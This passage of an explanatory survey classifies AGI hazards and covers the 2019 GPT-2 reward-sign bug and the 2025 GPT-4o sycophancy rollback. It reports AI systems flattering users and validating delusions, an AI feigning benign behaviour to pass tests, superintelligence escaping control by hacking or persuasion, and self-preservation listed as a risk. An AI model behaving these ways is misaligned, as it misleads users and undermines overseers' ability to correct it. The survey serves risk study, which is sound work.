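# Malfunction, misuse and harmful goals: how the literature classifies the hazards of artificial general intelligence

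## What is being classified, and the short answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up dozens of lists of the ways such a system, or a less capable predecessor, could do harm. Three dangers recur in them: a fault in the system's design, a person who builds or uses the system to do harm, and a system that pursues its goal competently but damages things the goal leaves out. This three-part list comes from human factors research, the study of how people and machines work together.

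Most broad classifications cover both malfunction and deliberate misuse, though some influential ones omit one of the two. Classifications also differ on where harmful goals belong. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the widest view of coverage. Its 2026 edition sorts risks from 74 existing frameworks by cause and classes 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and the rest as unclear. "Intentional" includes harm that an AI system causes in pursuit of a goal as well as harm by people, so the figure does not measure misuse alone. It does show that the literature as a whole covers more than accidents.

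Individual works can be much narrower. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, acknowledged that the owners of an AGI might use it for weapons or a political takeover, but limited their survey to systems that do harm even though their owners mean well. By contrast, one scheme in the literature review of *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers only malicious use, which it divides into digital, physical and political security. Another scheme in the same review has the headings "bad actors", "systemic risks" and "rogue AI", which leave no obvious place for a system that merely breaks.

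### What authors mean by AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to a press report cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the company's agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion or more in profits.

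Researchers who write about hazards also use "AGI" for different levels of ability. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took it to mean reasoning powers beyond those of humans. The standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is a well-educated adult, and on its tests of ten cognitive domains OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

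The same machine can count as AGI under one of these thresholds and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the main families of definitions, only those that measure task performance supported the claim. It failed, for example, under definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. One author did the scoring and others have not yet checked it, but the disagreement is clear enough from the definitions themselves.

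An AGI's level of ability matters for a list of hazards because some hazards require more ability than others. A program with no general intelligence can malfunction, and criminals can misuse it. A system that talks its keepers into releasing it needs powers of persuasion that Bostrom's AGI would have but an educated adult might lack. Two authors may therefore disagree about whether a hazard belongs on an AGI list because they disagree about how able an AGI is.

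### Hazard, risk and harm

Engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which people mix up in everyday speech. If a staircase has a loose tread, the tread is a hazard, a wrist broken by tripping on it is a harm, and the risk depends on how likely a fall is and how bad it would be. Similarly, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity.

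A loose stair tread is equally dangerous whether the carpenter used short screws, the wood rotted, or somebody took the screws out. A good definition of a hazard should therefore leave room for malice. The glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, avoids the word "accident" for this reason. However, it defines an incident as an "unplanned" event, which fits an attack only from the victim's point of view.

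Writers on AI usually say "risk" where an engineer would say "hazard". Slattery and colleagues, for instance, define an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI, and their database does not record likelihood or severity. In this sense, many "risk taxonomies" are taxonomies of hazards.

Bostrom proposed a narrower term, "artificial intelligence hazard", for computer-related risks in which the threat comes "primarily from the cognitive sophistication of the program" rather than from the actuators (motors, weapons and other means of acting on the world) that the system has at the start. He contrasted it with a "robot hazard", in which the danger comes from the physical equipment, as with an autonomous vehicle that can launch explosive missiles on its own initiative. A superintelligence that could communicate only through a text window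 might still escape by hacking or by persuading people, and then gain control of physical equipment. Yampolskiy (2015) quoted this definition in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* and presented a matrix of causes to explain how a system becomes dangerous.

The definition does not mention causes, but Bostrom's neighbouring entries come close to the three-part list. He described a "failure hazard", in which an information system malfunctions by accident or through a cyberattack, and a "misuse hazard", in which the system works to specification but serves a harmful purpose. Artificial intelligence hazards differed from both because the harm had more to do with the "agency" of the system itself. Bostrom recognised that the boundaries were not sharp. He gave the example of an email program that makes it too easy to send a private reply to everyone in the address book. It is unclear whether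 the program is working as intended, and the division of blame between designer and user is debatable.

### The three categories and the terms around them

Dysfunctional design, or malfunction, means that a fault in a system's specification, construction or testing causes harm nobody intended, as when an automatic defence system goes wrong and kills people. Malevolent design means building or altering a system to do harm. Misuse means using a system, usually one with other purposes, to do harm, as when a criminal has a general-purpose model write ransomware. Goal pursuit at the expense of other domains means that a system works competently towards a goal but damages things the goal does not mention. For example, a hospital scheduling system whose only goal is a shorter average wait might learn to put off patients whose appointments run long. Sotala and Yampolskiy give an extreme version,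 in which a machine with the goal of satisfying human preferences might alter people's brains to make their desires easy to satisfy.

The hospital scheduler is hard to place because it shares a feature with both malfunction and misuse. Nobody wanted the harm, as in a malfunction, but the scheduler does what its goal requires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a misused system, too, may function exactly as its designers meant it to. The case is a malfunction if a badly chosen goal counts as a design fault, but it needs another class if "malfunction" covers only systems that fail at their task.

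Both answers have prominent supporters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists a hypothetical system operating beyond anyone's control as a malfunction, along with fabricated information and flawed code. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause extreme harm, has one variable for autonomous misalignment and another for harmful human misuse.

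Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Definitions vary in breadth. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as a propensity to act against human intentions or values, which is broad enough to include a system that obeys its developer but acts against everyone else's values. Shah and colleagues restrict the word to harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, though they interpret "knowingly" broadly.

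Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrict or stop an AI system. It is an outcome with several possible causes, though authors often treat it as a near synonym of misalignment. The 2025 report distinguishes active loss of control, where systems work to undermine human control, from passive versions, where they do not. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a passive path in which obedient tools take over more and more decisions until replacing them becomes very hard. Even active loss of control need not start with misalignment, since someone may have designed or instructed the system to escape control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) broadens the idea further, arguing that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

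Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or the interaction of many actors, with no single culprit or fault. The usual example is a race in which each developer releases a system too early because its rivals might do so first. Shah and colleagues call a risk structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

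Many classifications separate causes that arise before deployment, the release of a system into real use, from those that arise after it. Slattery and colleagues use this division but concede that it is a simplification, because developers now monitor, retrain and update models in continuing cycles.

### The questions a classification can ask

Classifying hazards requires deciding what to ask about each one. The table lists five common questions and applies them to the imaginary hospital scheduler.

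| Question | Possible answers | The hospital scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | A person, an AI system, both together, or many actors at once | The system chose whom to put off; a person chose its goal |
| Did anyone intend it? | Yes, no, or unclear | No person did |
| When did the cause enter? | Before or after deployment | Before, if the goal came from the developer; after, if the hospital set it |
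| What did it damage? | Health, privacy, jobs, security, human control and so on | The health of patients with long appointments |
| Who can prevent it? | Developers, users, regulators, or several of them together | The developer, by changing the goal; the hospital, by checking who waits |

Most of the difficulty in classifying the case comes from the first two rows. The case looks like poor design if the sorter blames whoever set the goal, and like misalignment if the sorter blames the system that acted on it. Intention is also hard to judge. Slattery and colleagues call a harm intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the scheduler's postponements might qualify even though no human wanted them. The fourth question avoids these difficulties, but a hospital that knows only that patients came to harm cannot tell whether to look for a bug, a saboteur or a bad target.

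### Why the choice matters

The classes matter in practice because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues therefore group together pathways to harm that similar measures can address. A developer can counter misuse by limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model against theft. Ordinary safety engineering helps against faults, because testing and staged release allow problems to be found while the stakes are small.

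Access limits do not help with the scheduler, because its user is a hospital with every right to run it. Testing helps somewhat more, but only if the testers think to measure what the goal omits. The scheduler would score perfectly on a test of average waiting times. Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that a far more capable AI might also pretend to be benign for years and pass all the relevant tests. Shah and colleagues therefore want better human oversight of what a system learns in training. In case that fails, they also want monitoring and access controls that treat the system itself as an untrusted insider, unlike the access controls against misuse, which restrict its users.

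Structural risks need a different kind of remedy. Suppose a health ministry ranks hospitals by average wait, and every hospital buys a similar scheduler to keep its place. If one developer fixed its scheduler, the hospital that bought it would fall in the ranking. Shah and colleagues leave such problems out of their technical programme, arguing that they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

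## The three-part list in human factors research

The three-part list comes from a group of human factors researchers around Paul Salmon at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, who have applied their field's methods to AGI.

The introduction to *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (2023), by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, lists three hazards: dysfunctional design, malevolence, and a "prepotent" or superintelligent AGI that pursues goals "in the most efficient manner possible, creating unintended problems elsewhere". "Prepotent" means, roughly, too powerful for humanity to stop. Their example of the third hazard is Bostrom's imaginary machine that uses up the earth's resources to make paperclips.

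According to the paper, such threats can arise when a system pursues an ill-defined goal or changes its own goals. An ill-defined goal is as hard to distinguish from a design fault here as in the hospital scheduler example. A system that rewrites a sound goal is easier to distinguish from a badly designed one, though a critic could still blame the designer for allowing the change.

### How the list developed

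Salmon and two colleagues, Tony Carden and Peter Hancock, at first gave misuse a minor place. In *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2019), an article for The Conversation, they cited the physicist Max Tegmark's view that the problem would be intelligence rather than malevolence. Their examples included an AGI that prevents HIV by killing everyone who carries it, and a military drone that wipes out a community to make sure it destroys one target. They listed terrorism and cyberattacks among "less extreme" disruptions, along with job losses and mass surveillance.

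Salmon, Carden and Hancock then based their analysis in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (2021) on Prometheus, Tegmark's hypothetical AGI. They concluded that human factors specialists can and should contribute to AGI design. A literature review from the same year cites the paper for two concerns, that malevolent groups could create AGI for malicious use and that apparently well-meaning AGIs could have catastrophic unintended consequences. The 2023 article also cites it for the danger of overly efficient goal pursuit. Misuse was therefore a main concern by 2021, alongside harmful goals.

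The group had treated faulty design as something to control from the start. In the 2019 article, it called for controls on developers, inside the AGI, and in the surrounding system, such as regulation and monitoring. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* describes a three-year project to design and test controls in each category. Controls on developers should catch many design faults, but stopping a criminal who gets hold of a well-designed AGI would depend mainly on regulation and monitoring.

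### What the systematic review found

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review of which risks peer-reviewed journals had examined. A systematic review follows fixed rules for finding and selecting studies, so that other researchers can repeat it. On 26 August 2020, McLean and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's database.

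The search produced 136 records, 39 of them duplicates. The reviewers rejected 80 of the remaining 97 based on their titles and abstracts, read 17 in full and kept 11. The bibliographies of eligible articles yielded five more, for a total of 16.

Eight of the 16 were philosophical discussions. Five used modelling, two assessed existing legal or risk management arrangements, and one was a survey of public perceptions. One of the models, by Barrett and Baum (2017), was a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it. Its events included a rapid takeoff in the system's abilities, a failure of containment and unsafe goals.

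Only three articles described what the AGI would do. McLean and colleagues considered this a significant limitation, because most formal methods of risk assessment need a description of the system's tasks and goals. Their six categories therefore summarize scholars' worries but give little indication of which dangers are likely. The right-hand column below compares the categories with the three-part list, a comparison the reviewers did not make.

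| Risk category | Definition | Nearest part of the three-part list |
|---|---|---|
| AGI removing itself from the control of its human owners or managers | Problems of containment, confinement and control during development, and loss of control afterwards | None in particular: an outcome with several possible causes |
| AGIs being given or developing unsafe goals | Problems of goal safety, including human attempts to make goals safe and the AGI's own attempts as it improves itself | Harmful goal pursuit |
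| Development of unsafe AGI | The race to build the first AGI, including poor-quality and unsafe systems and heightened political and control issues | Dysfunctional design |
| AGIs with poor ethics, morals and values | An AGI without human morals, with the wrong morals, or without the capacity for moral reasoning and judgement | Harmful goal pursuit or dysfunctional design |
| Inadequate management of AGI | The capabilities of current risk management and legal processes | None: a weak safeguard |
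| Existential risks | General risks to humanity as a whole, including unfriendly AGI and human suffering | None: a scale of harm |

None of the six is deliberate misuse by people, though the paper's introduction warns of malevolent groups. The phrase "being given unsafe goals" comes closest, since a terrorist could give an AGI such a goal, but the definition concerns attempts to make goals safe, and a terrorist would not be attempting that. The "political and control issues" of a race might include a winner who uses AGI to dominate everyone else, but the definition does not mention this.

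### Why misuse is missing

One possible explanation is that the reviewers excluded books, conference papers, preprints, editorials, commentaries, earlier reviews and reports published outside journals. This removed a large part of the field's work. The reviewers acknowledged that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences, and noted that fewer than a third of the 314 references in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey were peer-reviewed journal articles. Yampolskiy's 2015 matrix, which includes AI that people make dangerous on purpose, was a preprint, so it was excluded.

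However, admitting more types of publication would not always have helped. The rules excluded Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey because it was a review, but that survey sets aside malicious owners. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that an AGI's indifference to human values alone could threaten humanity's existence.

Timing also mattered. The introduction cites the Prometheus paper for malevolent groups. That paper is a peer-reviewed journal article, the kind of source the reviewers wanted, but its journal accepted it on 19 November 2020, almost three months after the search.

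The search terms, another possible cause, probably made little difference. They included "accident" and "unintended behaviour" but no word for misuse or malice. However, an article needed to match only one term from a list that also contained "risk", "threat", "danger" and "security", and a paper on AGI terrorism would almost certainly use at least one of them.

The articles that qualified suggest a further reason. One of them, by Bradley (2020), concerned malicious AI, but by this it meant a machine that might itself be malicious, conceal its intentions and later turn on people. The reviewers found no military research, although a 2017 survey had linked nine of 45 active AGI projects to the military. They suggested that such research might be confidential or might not focus on risk. They described the danger as losing control of autonomous weapons to an AGI, not as a commander ordering an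 AGI to commit an atrocity.

The exclusions therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest seems to come from the date of the search and from this small literature's habit of treating the machine as the adversary. Readers who rely on the review alone could easily overlook misuse. Users of the MIT AI Risk Repository, the database that Slattery and colleagues built, are less likely to do so because it lists the six categories beside many other schemes. The repository featured the review in a December 2024 post, *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence*.

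### Disagreement among the ten authors

For the 2023 article, ten researchers independently answered the question of what the main risks of AGI are. Salmon assembled the answers, and the group allowed only minor changes to them. Salmon and colleagues report "broad agreement" that AGI potentially poses an existential threat, but the individual answers differ considerably.

Nancy Cooke denies that AGI is possible, because humans and machines are intelligent in different ways. If it did arrive, she would expect it to pose the same kind of risk as guns, planes or social media, which people can use for good or evil. Catherine Burns also locates the risk in people: "The risk is not AGI; the risk is us." Besides abuse, she fears that an AGI would learn hatred and bias from humans, which could happen without anyone intending it.

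Missy Cummings is more worried about people who believe that AGI already exists. She gives the example of Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car has driven itself well in some circumstances. These drivers mean no harm, and the car may be working as well as before. Such overtrust does not clearly fit the three-part list, unless the designer is at fault for encouraging it.

Tony Carden names value divergence and malicious use as sources of catastrophe, and adds a class of hazards he considers neglected, those that could arise during the early stages of AGI development. He expects narrow systems to become general gradually, with new risks arising as each added ability interacts with the people and systems around it. Because he defines this class by timing, it could include both malfunctions and misuse.

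Neville Stanton names both "well-intentioned (but misguided) actions" and malevolent intent, but does not say whose good intentions he means. The article's summary table attributes them to an AGI with ill-defined goals, which would put the danger under harmful goal pursuit. If Stanton meant the people who build or run the system, dysfunctional design would fit better. He also suggests that the biggest threat may be competition between states to own the first dominant AGI, a structural risk that the three-part list omits.

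Several of the others concentrate on goals. Salmon fears that an AGI could cause catastrophe simply by doing what its designers built it to do, and Scott McLean expects trouble from conflicting goals, as in a system that manages road transport. Chris Baber doubts the usual remedy of aligning an AGI with human values, because he thinks it wrongly assumes that people's values are clear and consistent enough to express as quantities. The summary table lists malicious use for only three of the ten: Carden, Cooke and Stanton.

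### Later studies

The group has since studied more specific systems, which addresses one of the review's criticisms. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues examined a future combat aircraft run by an AGI. They identified several sources of risk, including the point at which the AGI becomes superintelligent and humans can no longer manage it. *Summoning the demon?* (2023) applied three human factors methods to the same kind of system. The term "malevolent design" is awkward to apply to a combat aircraft, because its makers intend it to do harm but may regard that harm as legitimate.

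*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2024) examined a future road transport management system. Besides risks tied to the system's stated goals, it identified removal from human control, mismanagement of public relations and self-preservation. All three concern the system's own conduct, as do most of the review's categories.

A medical paper, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), instead divides the threats from AGI into two classes, misuse and misalignment. Under misuse, Armitage includes cyberattacks on health records, disinformation that discourages vaccination, and help with biological and other weapons. His examples of misalignment include an AGI that forces sterilization on people to improve maternal health. He also expects mass unemployment to damage health, but discusses it outside the two classes.

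This scheme has no separate class for malfunction. Armitage discusses wrong diagnoses and invented citations, but as harms of current AI. He supposes that even a human-level AGI could "operate without error", which rules out most malfunctions by assumption. The 2021 review covers poor-quality systems but omits misuse, which Armitage includes. Both include harmful goals.

One of the current harms he describes shows why that assumption matters. A commercial algorithm in the US health system used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how much care they needed. Because the system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the algorithm greatly underestimated how many Black patients had complex needs. Armitage classes this as algorithmic bias. But the algorithm resembles the hospital scheduler, since it may have predicted costs well and still done harm because cost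 was the wrong target. If an AGI made the same mistake, the two-part scheme could include it only as misalignment.

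## Dysfunctional design: a reversed reward in 2019 and a flattering chatbot in 2025

Machine learning researchers usually discuss dysfunctional design under the term "accidents". In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of an AI system. They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

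A designer may give a cleaning robot the wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase to finish faster, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. In other cases the designer knows the right objective, but it is impractical to check it often. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. Learning can also go badly when the objective is right, as when the robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.

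Amodei and colleagues also counted implementation errors as a cause of accidents, though none of their five research problems concerns an ordinary programming bug. Their scheme covers only the technical process, so it leaves out organisational causes such as a rushed release. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks handle poorly.

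A coding error makes a program do something other than what its designers specified. If the objective is badly specified, the program follows its instructions, but the instructions are wrong. Inadequate testing does no harm by itself, but it lets the other two faults reach users. In the hospital scheduler, a coding error might put the longest appointments first, while the target of a short average wait is a bad objective.

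### The sign error of 2019

The best-known coding error of this kind happened at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on human judgement because nobody can write down a formula for good prose. The model was a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict web text. In one task it had to continue passages of fiction in a "positive and happy" way.

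The language model wrote four continuations of each passage, and a paid labeller chose the best. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. They then used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to make the language model more likely to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. With only 5,000 human comparisons, they produced a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

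The reward model's score was not enough on its own, because a language model can find text that scores well and means nothing. One sample from a run without any safeguard contained the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's score. ρ is the original model and π is the model in training, so the fraction is how many times likelier the model in training is to write y than the original model. If both are equally likely to write it, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. If the model in training is eight times likelier, the logarithm is about 2.1. The number β sets the weight of this penalty.

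The penalty kept the model to text for which the reward model's scores were valid. It was also part of the task, because the labellers judged style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A reorganisation of the code then introduced a bug. According to Ziegler and colleagues, it reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. If each term had changed sign only once, the formula would have become −r plus the penalty, which rewards the model for drifting and should produce nonsense. The text stayed fluent, so the penalty must have changed sign twice, once by itself and once as part of the total. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, the script of an educational video, reconstructs the bug the same way but notes that OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

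The following table uses invented numbers and a fixed penalty for each text, although in real training the penalty changes as the model does.

| Continuation | Reward r | Penalty p | Intended score, r − p | Whole score reversed, −r + p | The 2019 bug, −r − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheerful, sensible sentence | 3 | 1 | **2** | −2 | −4 |
| String of happy words | 5 | 12 | −7 | **7** | −17 |
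| Fluent, sexually explicit sentence | −4 | 2 | −6 | 6 | **2** |

The string of happy words would score highest on reward alone, but the penalty for drift puts the cheerful sentence ahead. If the sign of the whole score is reversed, the string of happy words wins again because drift now raises the score. Under the 2019 bug, only the reward is reversed, so drift still lowers the score and the explicit sentence wins.

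OpenAI's instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its mood was positive. The reward model learned this, but the bug reversed the effect of its scores, so the language model was trained to produce the text that labellers had rated worst. It soon wrote nothing but explicit text, however innocent the passage. It could still write fluently because the bug did not reverse the effect of the penalty, which protected the command of English it had gained in its original training. A better reward model would have made the output worse, since it would have identified more accurately what people disliked.

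Some of the usual warning signs would probably have been missing too. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, engineers watch how far a model drifts during training, and a very large drift usually means a bug, but here the penalty was still limiting drift. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only when the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong.

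The harm was small. A commenter on the video script said it amounted to some annoyed content moderators. The script classifies the episode as "outer misalignment", meaning that the developers failed to specify what they wanted. That label fits the program that ran, but the formula the team had designed was sound, so someone who classifies the case by the formula will call it a bug instead.

### The same fault on purpose

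Four years earlier, Yampolskiy had imagined nearly the same fault with a different cause. In his example, a hacker breaks into a system designed to cure cancer and flips a sign in its fitness function, the formula that scores its results. The system may then try to maximize the number of cancer cases. Yampolskiy classed this as a deliberate cause and simple bugs as mistakes. He also noted that a cosmic ray can flip a single bit in a computer's hardware. If a system's friendliness depended on that bit, the flip could make the system unfriendly without any human involvement.

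A flipped reward sign is equally dangerous whether a programming mistake, a hacker or a cosmic ray caused it. An Andon cord, which lets people halt a process when they notice a problem, would work equally well in all three cases if someone were awake to pull it.

### A bad target without a bug

In the same project, Ziegler and colleagues also ran into a badly specified objective, this time with the code working properly. They trained the model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and it learned to copy from them. The version trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons on news and 96% on Reddit.

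Copying had the advantage that the summaries were usually true. But the team suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was quick to do, and concluded that the labels measured something different from the quality the team wanted. The paper also warns against using the same pool of labellers to train a model and then evaluate it. Good results would show that the model had learned to satisfy those labellers, but not that their judgements captured what mattered.

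Six years later, in April 2025, OpenAI made a similar mistake when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own figures, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The updated model flattered users, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. This behaviour is known as sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

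OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed the chatbot's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software blogger, found it "relatively thin". He preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

According to the second account, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its updates. It scores each answer on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals shape the model's final behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its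 primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights on reward signals can favor flattery without flipping a sign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.5 to 5.4. At equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 5.5. Both signals may be reasonable, and the code may combine them exactly as instructed.

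How closely this matches the real update is uncertain. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither of its accounts included the weights or an experiment that isolated one change from the others. For example, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### How the update passed its tests

The testing failure is better documented. OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the checks a model had to pass before release tested for it.

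OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease. It relied on the numbers, and later called that a mistake. The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then took users' approval as a sign that the training had worked. This is close to the circularity that Ziegler and colleagues had warned about.

The safety evaluations that could block a release also focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user, according to OpenAI, although they included tests of answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A flattering model could pass a test for misuse because its users were not trying to harm anyone. Some were asking for personal advice, and OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive acts.

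The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

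### Whether a faulty system could be dangerous

A sceptic might reply that a badly designed AGI would be too incompetent to cause a catastrophe, since broken machines are usually bad at what they do. *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops a version of this argument. It argues that developers remove the flaws that affect a system's main job and leave others in place, much as Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories didn't harm his chess. An AGI would then be especially unreliable at tasks it wasn't built for, such as conquering the planet. The same discussion includes the counter-argument that developers may train an AGI in many of the relevant skills anyway, including strategic planning and persuasion.

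The 2019 bug suggests a more basic reply, which is that a fault can give a system the wrong aim without reducing its ability. Researchers have studied this distinction in systems that face conditions unlike those of their training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent kept its skill at getting through levels but stopped going for the coin it was supposed to collect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes another agent that kept collecting keys efficiently after most of them had stopped being useful for opening boxes. Better planning would help an incompetent agent, but it could make an agent with the wrong aim more harmful. A system can learn the wrong goal even when the designer specifies the objective correctly, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) covers such cases.

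The distinction should not be pushed too far. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that outside the laboratory a wrong goal often makes a system fail at its job as well, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose goal is badly wrong. The two OpenAI cases fit this fairly well. Nobody would have released the model that wrote only obscenities, but OpenAI released the flattering model because its goal was only somewhat wrong and testers liked its responses.

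More recent evidence partly supports the sceptic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They asked a model each question at least 30 times, and classed its error as bias when it kept choosing the same wrong answer and as variance when its answers scattered. They called the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for completely inconsistent ones.

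The errors of models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted, across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI to cause accidents like industrial ones more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

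Critics dispute that these measurements support that forecast. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the study shifts between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. Even if the forecast is right, it only partly supports the sceptic. An erratic system in charge of a chemical plant could kill many people without pursuing any goal. The 2019 model was also highly coherent by this measure, since it made the same mistake every time.

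### Noticing in time

Both OpenAI cases ended because people could see the fault and undo it. GPT-2 could only produce text, and neither model tried to prevent its own correction. The cases are therefore no evidence of how likely such a fault is in an AGI, or of whether an AGI would let anyone repair it.

In the online forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant argued that a reversed sign would be catastrophic only if everything else about the AGI were nearly perfect, including its description of what people value. Another estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. They thought such a system would probably fail to learn at all and would be easy to switch off long before it could deceive anyone. Others were less confident, because developers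 in an arms race might skimp on checks and the mistake had already happened once at a leading company.

The one-in-a-million estimate came with an exception for a system that already knows a great deal about the world before anyone gives it a goal, though its author seriously doubted that AGI would arrive that way. GPT-2 makes the exception harder to dismiss, because it had learned to write before anyone attached a reward. That is why the bug produced fluent obscenity instead of noise. GPT-4o also learned from a large body of data before OpenAI shaped its behaviour with reward signals. Neither system, however, took its reward as a literal goal in the way the exception supposes.

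## Malevolent design and misuse: the argument and the espionage campaign of 2025

OpenAI repaired its two faulty models because nobody there had wanted the harm. Someone who intends harm has no reason to repair anything and may try to stop others from noticing. They can build a harmful system, direct a general-purpose system to do harm, or steal or corrupt someone else's system.

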